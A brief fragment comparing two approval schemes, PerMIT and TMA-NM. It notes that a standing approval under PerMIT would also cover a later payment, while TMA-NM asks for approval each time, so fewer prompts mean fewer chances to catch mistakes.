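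Fewer questions also mean fewer chances to catch a mistake. With PerMIT, one careless approval of 9028 would also cover next month's payment, while TMA-NM would prompt for approval again.
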